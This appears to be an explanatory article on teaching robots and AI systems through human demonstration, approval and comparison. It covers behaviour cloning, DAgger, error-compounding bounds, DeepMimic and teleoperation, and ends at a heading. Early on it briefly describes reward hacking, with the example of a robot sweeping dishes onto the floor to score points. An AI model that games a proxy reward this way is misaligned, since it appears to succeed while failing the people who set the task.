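# Teaching AI systems what people want by demonstration and by approval, and the limits of each

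## Three ways to tell a machine what is wanted

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on people's demonstrations of a task or their judgements of what the system has done. Researchers have applied these methods to simulated robots, video games and language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of this work uses three kinds of feedback. A person can record themselves doing the task, approve or disapprove of something the system did, or pick the better of two things it did.

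All three are substitutes for a formula that measures success. A system that learns needs some such measure, and in games one is readily available. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a win can count as positive and a loss as negative, with the game score supplying the rest. Most tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Any formula for success would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and no reading corresponds to "clean". A designer can use a rough approximation instead, but a system trained on it may score highly without doing what the designer meant, a failure known as reward hacking. For example, a robot that earned a point for each object that left the table could earn every point by sweeping the dishes onto the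 floor.

### A backflip as a formula

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI wanted a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation page for the current version of the simulation, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, joined by three motorized hinges. The program controlling it runs 125 times per simulated second. Each time, it reads eleven numbers (the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and the joints, and the speeds of all the parts) and returns three, which set the torque, or twisting force, at each hinge.

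The robot's policy is the rule that turns those eleven numbers into three, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of what the system observed and did, which for Hopper means up to 1,000 steps with fourteen numbers at each. A reward function is a formula that gives each situation or action a score. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. An untrained policy outputs roughly random torques. The training algorithm collects the resulting trajectories, adds up the reward along each, and adjusts the network so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. It then repeats this with the slightly better policy. The same terms apply to a language model, where the policy chooses the next word and the text so far takes the place of the sensor readings.

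The algorithm works the same way whatever the reward function measures, so what the robot learns depends on the formula. Hopper's standard formula, which Gymnasium also documents, gives a fixed reward for every step on which the robot stays upright, adds its forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for large torques. This produces hopping but cannot produce a flip, because under the default settings the run ends as soon as the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

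So the researchers had to write a new one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, gives it as a few lines of code, which come to this:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Backward spin is how fast the torso rotates backwards, and height is the height of the torso. Joint effort is the torque at each hinge times the hinge's turning speed, summed over the three hinges, so it grows when the motors drive the joints hard. Backward speed is how fast the whole robot slides backwards. The spin multiplies the other terms, which only enlarge the reward for spinning, so a robot that stands still earns nothing, however tall it stands, and one that rolls forwards normally loses points.

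The formula has no term for landing. Landing on the foot helps only indirectly, because a robot lying on its back has trouble starting to spin again. The formula matches the idea of a backflip only loosely. At a backward spin of 5 radians per second, ignoring effort and sliding, it gives a reward of 8 per step when the torso is two metres up and about 5.5 when it is thirty centimetres off the ground. If Hopper could keep up the same spin while tumbling along the floor, it would collect roughly two-thirds of the reward for a flip in mid-air.

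The researchers spent two hours on this formula, and it made Hopper flip. But OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip the same group had taught by asking a person to choose between short video clips. The post describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

Writing the formula has since become easier. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward code for a Hopper backflip from a description in plain English. People still had to watch the videos and agree on whether the result was a backflip. The difficulty is greater with chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* singles out language models as systems whose desired behaviour is hard to capture in any simple scoring rule.

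### Demonstration, approval and comparison

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task or, for a language model, an answer that a person wrote. It gives the machine an action for every situation in the example. A training procedure can copy these actions directly, which researchers call behaviour cloning, or try to infer the demonstrator's goal. Either way, the person must be able to perform the task in a form that the machine can use. For Hopper, that means choosing three torques 125 times per simulated second. Even a gymnast would have little advantage, because she is used to moving two legs and two arms and has never had to think of a somersault as a list of torques.

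Approval feedback is a person's judgement of a single behaviour on its own, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it as a mapping from a single behaviour to a number, which can be as coarse as −1 or +1 or as fine as a mark out of ten. Knox and Stone explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that the person only has to observe the behaviour, judge its quality and send a signal that a program can convert into a number, such as a button press or a spoken "good". The person giving these judgements is called an evaluator, and may be a paid worker, an expert or a user of the product.

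In a comparison, an evaluator chooses the better of two behaviours. The machine is told which one was chosen but receives no score for either. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the interface used at DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that worked with OpenAI on the backflip project. Two clips appear side by side above four buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, can't tell. The instructions, which Christiano and colleagues reprint, tell evaluators to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only by what they see in it. For video games, evaluators are also told to play the game for five minutes first, because a short clip often makes no sense to someone who has never played. Evaluators therefore need some familiarity with the task, but no particular skill at it. Unlike approval, comparison doesn't require them to decide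 how good an attempt must be to count as good.

| Kind of feedback | What the person must do | What the machine receives | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Perform the task | A trajectory or a written answer to follow | Nothing |
| Approval feedback | Judge one attempt | A verdict or a mark for that attempt | One attempt |
| Comparison | Rank two attempts | Which of the two is better, or that they tie | Two attempts |

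The last column affects the order in which things can happen. A person can record a demonstration before any trained system exists, but a verdict needs behavior to judge, and at the start of training there is only the aimless behavior of an untrained policy.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) builds this difference into a classification drawn from a survey of 141 papers. It classes demonstrations as instruction about behaviour the person has imagined, and approval and comparisons as evaluation of behaviour the person has observed. Approval covers a single behaviour, while a comparison sets two against each other. Many research papers call approval "evaluative feedback", but "approval" is less ambiguous because Metz and colleagues count comparisons as evaluative too. Their survey also includes corrections, advice, written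 rules and grimaces. They observe that users of commercial chatbots can usually only give a thumbs up or down, or pick between two answers.

### Performing and recognising

Hopper's backflip is one of many behaviours that a person can recognise at once but could not perform using the machine's controls. The first aim Christiano and colleagues listed was a method for tasks "for which we can only *recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". They argued that copying a demonstrator does not directly apply to behaviours that are hard for humans to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape.

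Their paper is usually cited for this point, and it deserves the credit for making recognition the basis of training with large neural networks, but Knox and Stone had made the observation eight years earlier. They wrote that some machines have more moving parts than a simple set of controls can handle, and that only an expert can demonstrate some tasks, such as flying a simulated helicopter. They held that a trainer who can judge the overall quality of the behaviour should still be able to give feedback, however difficult the task.

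In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, extended this observation beyond robots. It explicitly assumes that for many of the tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If that holds, people can train systems to do tasks that people could not do themselves. The paper notes that the assumption can fail for tasks where the whole output is a yes or a no, and checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. For these tasks it proposes asking for an explanation as well, because people typically find it easier to assess an explanation than to come up with one.

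Evaluators can also recognise only what they can see. The standard simulated-robot tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties from their experiments because a person watching a video cannot see torque. OpenAI's hand-written backflip formula, by contrast, includes a term for joint effort, which an evaluator could not have asked for directly and might not have noticed was missing.

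Approval carries less information than a demonstration, because a demonstrator picks one course of action out of a practically unlimited number, while someone pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button picks one of two options. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, nevertheless treated it as a method in its own right. They sorted the ways of teaching a machine into showing it what to do, telling it what to do, and "shaping" it with positive and negative signals. The word "shaping" comes from research on animal learning, where a trainer rewards successively better approximations of a trick. A trainer can teach a dog to roll over this way without demonstrating the trick, and can start by rewarding a half-turn.

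The better reason for distinguishing demonstration from approval is that they provide different information. A demonstration shows what a competent person does in the situations they happened to meet, while approval responds to what this particular machine does, including its mistakes. Approval can also be negative, unlike an ordinary demonstration. A machine that learns by copying picks up the demonstrator's clumsiness, but an evaluator only judges, so the machine may in principle become better at the task than the person who trained it. Knox and Stone accordingly described their kind of training as distinct from demonstration and "probably complementary" to it.

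Each method also leaves out information. An evaluator who marks a failed flip as bad does not identify which torque at which moment spoiled it, or what would have been better, so the training algorithm has to find both through further trials. A demonstration supplies this detail by giving an action for every step, but only along the path the demonstrator took.

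## How machines learn by copying, and why small errors grow

Behaviour cloning, the direct copying of a demonstrator's actions, is a prediction problem. The recorded demonstrations become a list of situations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took. The training algorithm adjusts the policy until it gives a high probability to the demonstrator's action in each situation. After training, the policy acts alone and must handle whatever situations its own actions lead to.

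Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The usual choice is the log loss:

loss = − Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π gives to action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The loss is therefore largest for a policy that gives the demonstrator's actions probabilities near zero. For continuous actions such as torques, π(a | s) is a probability density. If that density is a bell curve of fixed width, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.

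Supervised fine-tuning of a chatbot uses the same loss formula. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the answer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this loss is also the basis of language modelling in general.

The formula has no term for whether the task succeeds. A low loss means only that the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions well in the situations the demonstrator faced.

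### The missing recoveries

ALVINN was a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It was tiny by current standards. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels fed five hidden units, which fed 30 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes training the first version on simulated road images. This took a lot of computing, and the simulated roads didn't always match real ones. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a network trained on roads that curved too little had trouble with a sharp bend.

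He then switched to copying a human driver. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network trained to match the driver's steering from the live camera image. Afterwards, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in the training data.

This only worked after Pomerleau had corrected a flaw in the data. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of a van recovering after drifting towards the edge. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau observed that the network would occasionally stray from the centre when driving for itself, and would then need a skill that the driver had never had to show.

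He generated the missing examples himself. He knew where the camera sat on the van, so he could calculate roughly what it would have shown from up to 1.25 metres to either side, or with the van turned by up to 6 degrees. He made 14 altered images from each real one, and for each he calculated a steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The recoveries in ALVINN's training data therefore came from geometry and a simple model of steering. Few tasks have such a formula. For example, there is no similar way to calculate how a software engineer would continue a bug fix that somebody else had started in the wrong file.

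Pomerleau also found a failure that the shifted images did not prevent. He trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right side, and it drove well in that direction. On the way back, it swerved from one side of the road to the other because it had learned to rely mainly on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. In the training data, following the ditch and following the road required the same steering, so both strategies produced the same loss.

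### How the errors add up

The mismatch between the demonstrator's situations and the learner's own is known as distribution shift, or covariate shift. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that it can make the cost of errors grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

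J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a run of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. π* is the demonstrator's policy, and ε is the average chance per step that the copy chooses a different action, measured in the situations the demonstrator meets. T appears as a square because the copy has T chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake can spoil all the remaining steps.

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step and no way back after the first error. It is still on track after step t with probability 0.99^t, so the probability that it has failed by then is 1 − 0.99^t. Adding this up over 100 steps gives the expected number of steps in failure:

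Σ (1 − 0.99^t) = 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 100 − 62.8 = 37.2

If the policy instead recovers at once, each error affects only one step, and the total is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The totals are much smaller for a shorter task.

| Expected steps in failure, 1% error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No way back | about 0.5 | about 37 |
| Immediate recovery | 0.1 | 1 |

Making the task ten times longer multiplies the number of failed steps by ten for the policy that recovers and by about 70 for the one that doesn't. Growth with the square of the task's length would give a factor of 100. The factor is lower here because a run can't fail on more steps than it has, and it rises to about 89 if the chance of error is 0.1%. Ross and Bagnell's bound is a worst case. For 100 steps and a 1% error, it allows up to 100 extra failed steps, which is no restriction because the run has only 100 steps.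 But Ross and colleagues point out that the square can't be removed from the bound, because on some problems failures really do grow that fast.

### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Because the trouble comes from situations the demonstrator never visits, one remedy is to let the learner find those situations and ask the expert what to do there. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy by ordinary behaviour cloning. That policy then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled situations to the existing data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. Finally, it keeps the policy that did best on validation data. In the early rounds the expert can also take control some of the time, because a bad first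 policy may otherwise collect situations that a better one will never meet.

For ALVINN, this would mean letting the network steer while a driver in the passenger seat recorded which way he would have turned the wheel. When the van drifted towards the verge, his recorded correction would add a real example of how to recover to the training data.

Ross and colleagues proved that one of the policies DAgger produces satisfies

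J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the situations collected over all the rounds, so it differs from the ε in the cloning bound. The most extra failed steps that one wrong action can cause, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, is u. Where the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the number of extra failed steps grows in proportion to the task's length. With u equal to 1, a 1% error over 100 steps adds about one failed step, plus the constant. But if a single wrong action is fatal, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the number can again grow with the square of the task's length.

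This version of the guarantee also assumes unlimited trajectories in every round, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to u times T. The guarantee doesn't ensure that ε is small. A simple network that can copy a driver in the middle of the road may have no setting of its weights that also fits every odd position the learner gets into.

DAgger demands much more of the expert than a demonstration does, because the expert has to stay available throughout training and give the right action for situations that a competent person would have avoided. Ross and colleagues tested it with a human expert in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, and with a near-optimal planning program in Super Mario Bros. The program can label thousands of frames without tiring, but a person has to choose steering angles for a car that doesn't respond to them, which is an unnatural way to drive. In a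 later variant called HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over when things go wrong. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses this variant in robot experiments. In either form the expert must know what to do, so DAgger does not help with tasks that no person can perform.

### When length stops mattering

For over a decade, it seemed that a system's errors would grow with the square of the number of steps in a task unless it could go back to the expert during training. Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning, which never goes back to the expert, can avoid this growth under certain conditions.

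The calculation above assumed a 1% error rate per step for tasks of any length. But a 100-step demonstration contains ten times as many examples as a 10-step one, so a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations might make fewer errors per step when the demonstrations are longer. The older analysis did not capture this because it used a loss that only counts disagreements, and with that loss the error rate need not fall as demonstrations get longer.

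The log loss behaves differently. Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities at every step gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training with this loss fits complete trajectories. Foster and colleagues then consider the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this chance is the same whether one follows the expert's runs or the copy's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. Distribution shift then no longer adds a factor of its own. Their bound on how much less reward the copy earns than the expert is

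J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

In this formula J is total reward, whereas Ross and Bagnell's J was total cost. R is the most reward a whole run can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses between. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect R. If every step can earn a separate reward, R and the shortfall grow in proportion to the length, not to its square.

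In the earlier example, suppose the number of demonstrations stays the same and the error per step falls from 1% to 0.1% as the task grows from 10 steps to 100. A policy that cannot recover from an error then spends about 0.53 of the 10 steps in failure on the shorter task and 4.9 of the 100 on the longer one, which is roughly 5% of the run in both cases.

The result requires that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, |Π| grows with the length of the task. The expert must also be consistent. If the expert's choices are partly random and every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes in the task are easy to repair.

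Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better than cloning in every case. They still expect such methods to help in practice, for reasons that have little to do with the length of the task. In one constructed example, the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but correcting a wrong first move is easy. A cloned policy has to learn that rule, while DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the correction.

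Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained networks to act as experts, recorded demonstrations of different lengths, and then trained fresh networks of the same design to copy them. For a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between the copy's performance and the expert's did not grow noticeably with length, but it did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer strings.

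The copy could represent the expert because both used the same design, but nobody can ensure this when the demonstrator is human. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when the type of model cannot represent the expert, results from training on the log loss again get worse with length. The 2024 result therefore removes the squared dependence on length in an idealised case, and how close a human demonstrator comes to that case is an empirical question.

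### When actions are continuous

The argument about the first disagreement treats two actions as either the same or different. That works for words and game buttons, but not for steering angles, because the copy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. From n examples, a learner can estimate a well-behaved function to within about 1/n, yet its chance of giving exactly the right value remains zero. By the standard Foster's proof needs, such a copy is wrong at every step, so the bound no longer restricts anything. Rounding the actions to a grid does not fix this, because the rounding errors can also compound.

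Simchowitz and colleagues went on to show how bad the continuous case can get. They looked at systems that are stable in a strong sense: after a disturbance the system returns towards its previous course exponentially fast, like a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. The expert in their setting is smooth and consistent. One would expect small copying errors to die out here. But they constructed a family of such tasks in which, for any learner that produces a similarly simple policy, the error when the policy runs is at least

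constant × 1.05^T × ε

until it reaches a fixed ceiling. Here ε is the scale of error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own data. The factor 1.05^T is about 1.6 over 10 steps and about 130 over 100.

The instability comes from the copy's own reactions. In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations don't reveal which. Each expert's behavior is stable in its own system but not in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would fail to copy either expert. Any simple policy that copies the expert closely therefore risks amplifying small deviations in one of the two systems. In a simulation of a system like this, sending no commands, or random ones, eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

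The result applies to every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning if it has no further contact with the system. It is a worst-case result, which proves that errors grow exponentially in some stable, smooth tasks but doesn't establish how common such tasks are among those people want robots to do. Errors did not grow with task length in Foster's simulated walker, even though it also has continuous actions.

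The two results define a successful copy differently. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly with high probability, while Simchowitz and colleagues study cases where it can only come close. The results also differ in the type of policy they consider, since the exponential bound applies to policies that vary smoothly with the situation, react only to the current situation, and add the same randomness everywhere. The construction behind the bound no longer works if any of these three restrictions is removed.

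Two popular techniques in robotics do so. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually refining random noise, so its randomness can vary with the situation. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at a time and carries them out without new observations in between. In the simulation, a diffusion policy outperformed ordinary cloning, and adding chunks of four or eight actions improved it further.

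Better data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Pomerleau used shifted images for much the same purpose. If the system is unstable to begin with and the demonstrations lack this spread, errors can grow exponentially under any method that relies on recordings alone.

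### Robots and software agents since 2025

Almost every large robot policy now uses action chunking, and a common explanation is that it limits compounding error. An early mistake cannot influence the later actions in a chunk, because the policy has already chosen them. Recent experiments suggest that this is only part of the reason.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that a person's action was easier to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier than from the current image. Policies that chose one action at a time, but based it on an old observation, did as well as chunking or better. Chunking did reduce compounding error compared with a policy that reacts to the current image, but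 in many tasks a delay alone gave the same benefit. According to Lazzati and colleagues, chunking also helps because the policy learns to predict the same action from many different earlier moments, and so behaves like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel. Running such a policy with random delays matched ordinary chunking on simulated and real robots.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured error growth directly by adding a small error to an action and tracking its effect. The error did not reliably shrink, whether the policy carried out the rest of its chunk or chose again with fresh information. Most of the growth came early, so a short measurement could greatly overestimate how far an error would spread in the long run. An error that doubles over the first few steps may then level off, so a robot failure does not necessarily involve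 exponential growth.

DAgger has become more practical for language-model agents, which are programs that work through a task over many turns by calling tools and reading the results. The expert can be a stronger model, which can label any situation at any time. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a weaker student model starts a software task and the expert model finishes it. The training data then include situations the expert might never have got into by itself, such as searching for a bug in the wrong file.

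In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained students of about 4 and 8 billion parameters using an expert of about 30 billion. At each turn, a weighted coin toss decided whether the student or the expert acted, and the student acted more often as training went on. The expert supplied a label at every turn, whichever model acted. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the students solved 27.3% and 29.8%, beating the best of the other training methods tried by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. On a separate set of 100 held-out tasks, the gains were only one and three tasks, which could be due to chance.

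These gains are consistent with Foster's proof that consulting the expert brings no general advantage, because the proof assumes that the student can represent the expert exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters probably cannot represent one with 30 billion exactly, which may be why it benefits more from labels for its own mistakes. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. Their method also teaches the student what people want only indirectly, since the student copies a model and inherits whatever that model learned from people.

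## Behaviours that people cannot demonstrate

Behaviour cloning and DAgger both need an expert who can do the task in a form the machine can record. A demonstration may be impossible, or too poor to be worth copying, for at least five reasons:

- The machine's body is unlike a person's. Hopper has one leg and no arms, so nobody can do its backflip for it.
- The task is too fast or involves too many joints at once. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026) describes a small pilot study in which operators controlled robot hands remotely. They had particular trouble with a box, because they had to form the grasp, time the contact and apply the force together.
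- The people available lack the skill. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), novices tried to show a robot arm how to wrap a cable around a fixture. Their success rate was between 48.8% and 58.1%, depending on how they controlled the arm.
- Showing failure and recovery would be dangerous or costly. To record how a van gets back to the middle of the road from the edge of a ditch, a driver first has to steer it to the ditch.
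- Nobody knows how to do it. A mathematician cannot write out the proof of a conjecture that is still open.

Better equipment helps with unfamiliar bodies, fast movements and unskilled operators, and simulation removes most of the danger of failing. But neither helps people demonstrate a solution that nobody knows.

### One recording, several bodies

OpenAI's researchers taught Hopper to flip by comparing video clips. A year later, in *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) taught a simulated humanoid to backflip from a 1.75-second recording of a person. The recording was made with motion capture, which tracks the positions of an actor's limbs.

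Motion capture shows where each limb was but not the forces that moved it, so there were no actions for behaviour cloning to copy. Peng and colleagues turned the recording into a reward function instead, and let reinforcement learning find the actions. At each moment the character earned

reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint speeds + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

Each term is 1 when the character matches the recording exactly and falls towards 0 as it departs from it. The pose term, for example, is

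pose = exp(−2 × Σ (angle error)²)

where the sum runs over the joints and the errors are in radians. If one joint is off by half a radian, about 29 degrees, the term is 0.61. If five joints are off by that much, it is 0.08.

The policy chose 36 numbers thirty times a second to set target angles for the joints, and a simple controller converted the targets into torques. Training used 72 million samples. If each sample is one decision, learning this skill, which takes less than two seconds to perform, took almost four weeks of simulated movement.

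Even with this reward, the character was unlikely to discover a flip by accident, because it had to take off correctly before it could find out that turning over in mid-air earned reward. Peng and colleagues therefore started each attempt at a random moment of the recording, so that some attempts began with the character already upside down. They also ended an attempt as soon as the character's head or torso touched the ground. When they left out the mid-air starts, the character learned to make a small backwards hop while staying upright. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hop scored 0.730 and the real flip 0.791. The scores were close, and the researchers discovered the failure by looking at the movement.

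The same recording also worked for a heavier body. Peng and colleagues copied the joint angles to a simulated model of Atlas, a humanoid robot with almost four times the mass of the original character, and trained a new policy, which performed the flip and scored 0.630. Atlas needed different commands to make the same movement, since the policy trained for the lighter body scored only 0.014 when they ran it on Atlas without retraining.

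A demonstration can also be drawn by an artist. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018) describes a simulated Tyrannosaurus that learned to walk from a series of drawn poses, since a real one cannot be motion-captured. The same approach worked for a dragon whose policy had to choose 94 numbers at a time. An artist can draw how the dragon should move even though no person could control that many joints directly.

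All of this still requires someone to decide which part of one body corresponds to which part of the other. That is easy to do between a person and Atlas, because both have two arms and two legs. For Hopper, there is no obvious rule for turning a gymnast's movements into three joint angles.

In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) left this matching to human judgement. They showed an evaluator short clips from a six-second YouTube video of a person doing a backflip, next to clips of Hopper. The evaluator rated how similar each pair looked, from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict these ratings from the video frames and Hopper's sensor readings, and its predictions served as the reward. After 365 ratings, Hopper did a backflip.

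Gandhi and colleagues show the YouTube flip in a series of still frames, without a score. They measured performance only in an easier version, where the video showed another simulated Hopper. In that version, 350 ratings produced two flips in eight seconds, and 350 comparisons of the kind Christiano and colleagues used produced one. But the Hopper in the video had learned its flip from OpenAI's hand-written formula, so somebody had already solved the task another way.

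The YouTube flip suggests a way round Christiano and colleagues' objection to teaching very non-human bodies by copying. A person's backflip could guide Hopper once an evaluator had judged, hundreds of times, what resembled it. The person in the video demonstrated the movement, but a form of approval feedback linked it to Hopper's body.

### Failing safely

Peng and colleagues also avoided the need for demonstrations that would be dangerous to record. One of their clips shows a person jumping and landing on flat ground. They trained a character to reproduce the landing while jumping off a two-metre ledge, and it adapted the movement to the longer fall.

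The trained characters could also recover from pushes, although neither the recordings nor the training included any. The running character, which weighed 45 kilograms, stayed on its feet after a forward push of 720 newtons (roughly the weight of a 73-kilogram person) lasting a fifth of a second. Peng and colleagues suspect that this robustness came largely from the random variation that reinforcement learning adds to a policy's actions during training. That variation repeatedly put the character slightly off course, and it had to recover by itself. A behaviour-cloning policy gets no such practice, which is why its small errors can accumulate.

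This depends on having a simulator, because a physical robot would break if it kept falling for weeks. The simulator is only useful if movements that work in it also work in reality. For tasks that involve handling soft, slippery or awkwardly shaped objects, many researchers still prefer to record demonstrations on the robot itself.

### Remote control, guidance by hand and motion mapping

A person can demonstrate a task by controlling the robot remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation. The operator moves a joystick, a phone or their own hands, and the robot follows. The recording contains the robot's own camera images and movements, so no one has to translate human movements into robot movements.

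How well people can demonstrate a task depends heavily on the interface. In *TeleDex* (2026), people produced successful demonstrations of picking up and opening objects faster with a phone-based controller than with a keyboard or a 3D mouse. Keyboard users struggled to control rotations in particular. Joystick users in *How Should We Teach Robots?* had a related problem, because they had to break a single movement into separate shifts and turns and think about which button to press next. Their demonstrations of the cable task lasted 61 seconds on average. Steering the robot with hand gestures took longer, at 73 seconds, partly because the tracking was unstable.

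The most successful method for the cable was moving the robot arm through the task by hand. Even without a joystick and buttons to operate, novices succeeded only about 58% of the time, so some of the difficulty lay in the task itself. *DexDirect* (2026) extends guidance by hand to an arm with a dexterous hand, for tasks such as pulling out a Jenga block and typing on a keyboard, and confirms that policies can learn from the recordings.

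Demonstrating a task without the robot is even faster. People do the task with their own hands while sensors record them, and software converts their movements into robot movements. *RoboPaint* (2026) compared this method with remote control on six tasks, using trained operators for both. Remote control took 2.57 times as long for picking up an object and putting it down, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder tasks such as clearing a table or folding clothes.

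Recording human hands directly saves time, but a human hand can do things a robot hand can't. *WHED* (2026) notes that recordings from sensor gloves often contain movements that are impossible for the robot, because the glove doesn't keep the wearer within the robot's limits. Ordinary video shows a hand closing on an egg but not how hard the fingers press. Policies trained only on video often need further training on remotely controlled demonstrations before they work on a real robot.

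Forces are a problem for remote control too. In the pilot study with the box, the software did not always reproduce the operator's finger positions, especially when the hand was wide open. Operators also had no direct control over the torque at each joint, so they could not deliberately press harder with one finger. After long practice they could often make a mixer or a waffle iron move more or less as intended, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* reports that the contacts between fingers and object still differed from those in the human demonstration. A policy that copies such a recording also copies those contacts.

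Whole-body robots are at an earlier stage. *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026) describes operators using virtual-reality headsets to control a humanoid as it carried tools and painted a sheet of paper with a roller. Both tasks took much longer than they did by hand. An operator with headset experience was faster than a novice, which suggests that operators need skill with the equipment as well as skill at painting.

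### Letting the robot do what the operator cannot

*Hybrid Imitation Learning* (van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that "what an operator can demonstrate bounds what imitation learning can learn". A robot's wrist can make several full turns, return to exactly the same viewpoint, or hold an angle perfectly still. People find it difficult or impossible to do these things, so their demonstrations leave them out or include clumsy versions.

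Their remedy is to divide the work between a programmer and the operator. The programmer writes a short routine, such as gripping a bottle cap, turning it, letting go, turning back and repeating. During the demonstration, the operator presses a button to start the routine at the right moment. The recording includes the button press, so the policy learns to press the button itself.

On a real robot, a policy with this button unscrewed the cap in 14 of 21 attempts. A policy without the button succeeded in 8 and tended to lift the cap too early, because a closed cap and a cap that has turned once look the same on camera. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

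A simulated test provides stronger evidence. A robot that could see only through a wrist-mounted camera had to thread a nut onto a peg. Van Haastregt and colleagues took existing human demonstrations and inserted a routine that moved the arm to a fixed position from which the peg was visible. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 53.1%, over 1,500 attempts with each version. All the improvement came after the robot had picked up the nut, as expected if the routine was responsible.

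This method gets around the operator's physical limits because the person demonstrating only has to know when to unscrew a cap. But it needs a programmer who already knows how to unscrew one and can write down the steps.

### Why a copied answer is limited by its writer

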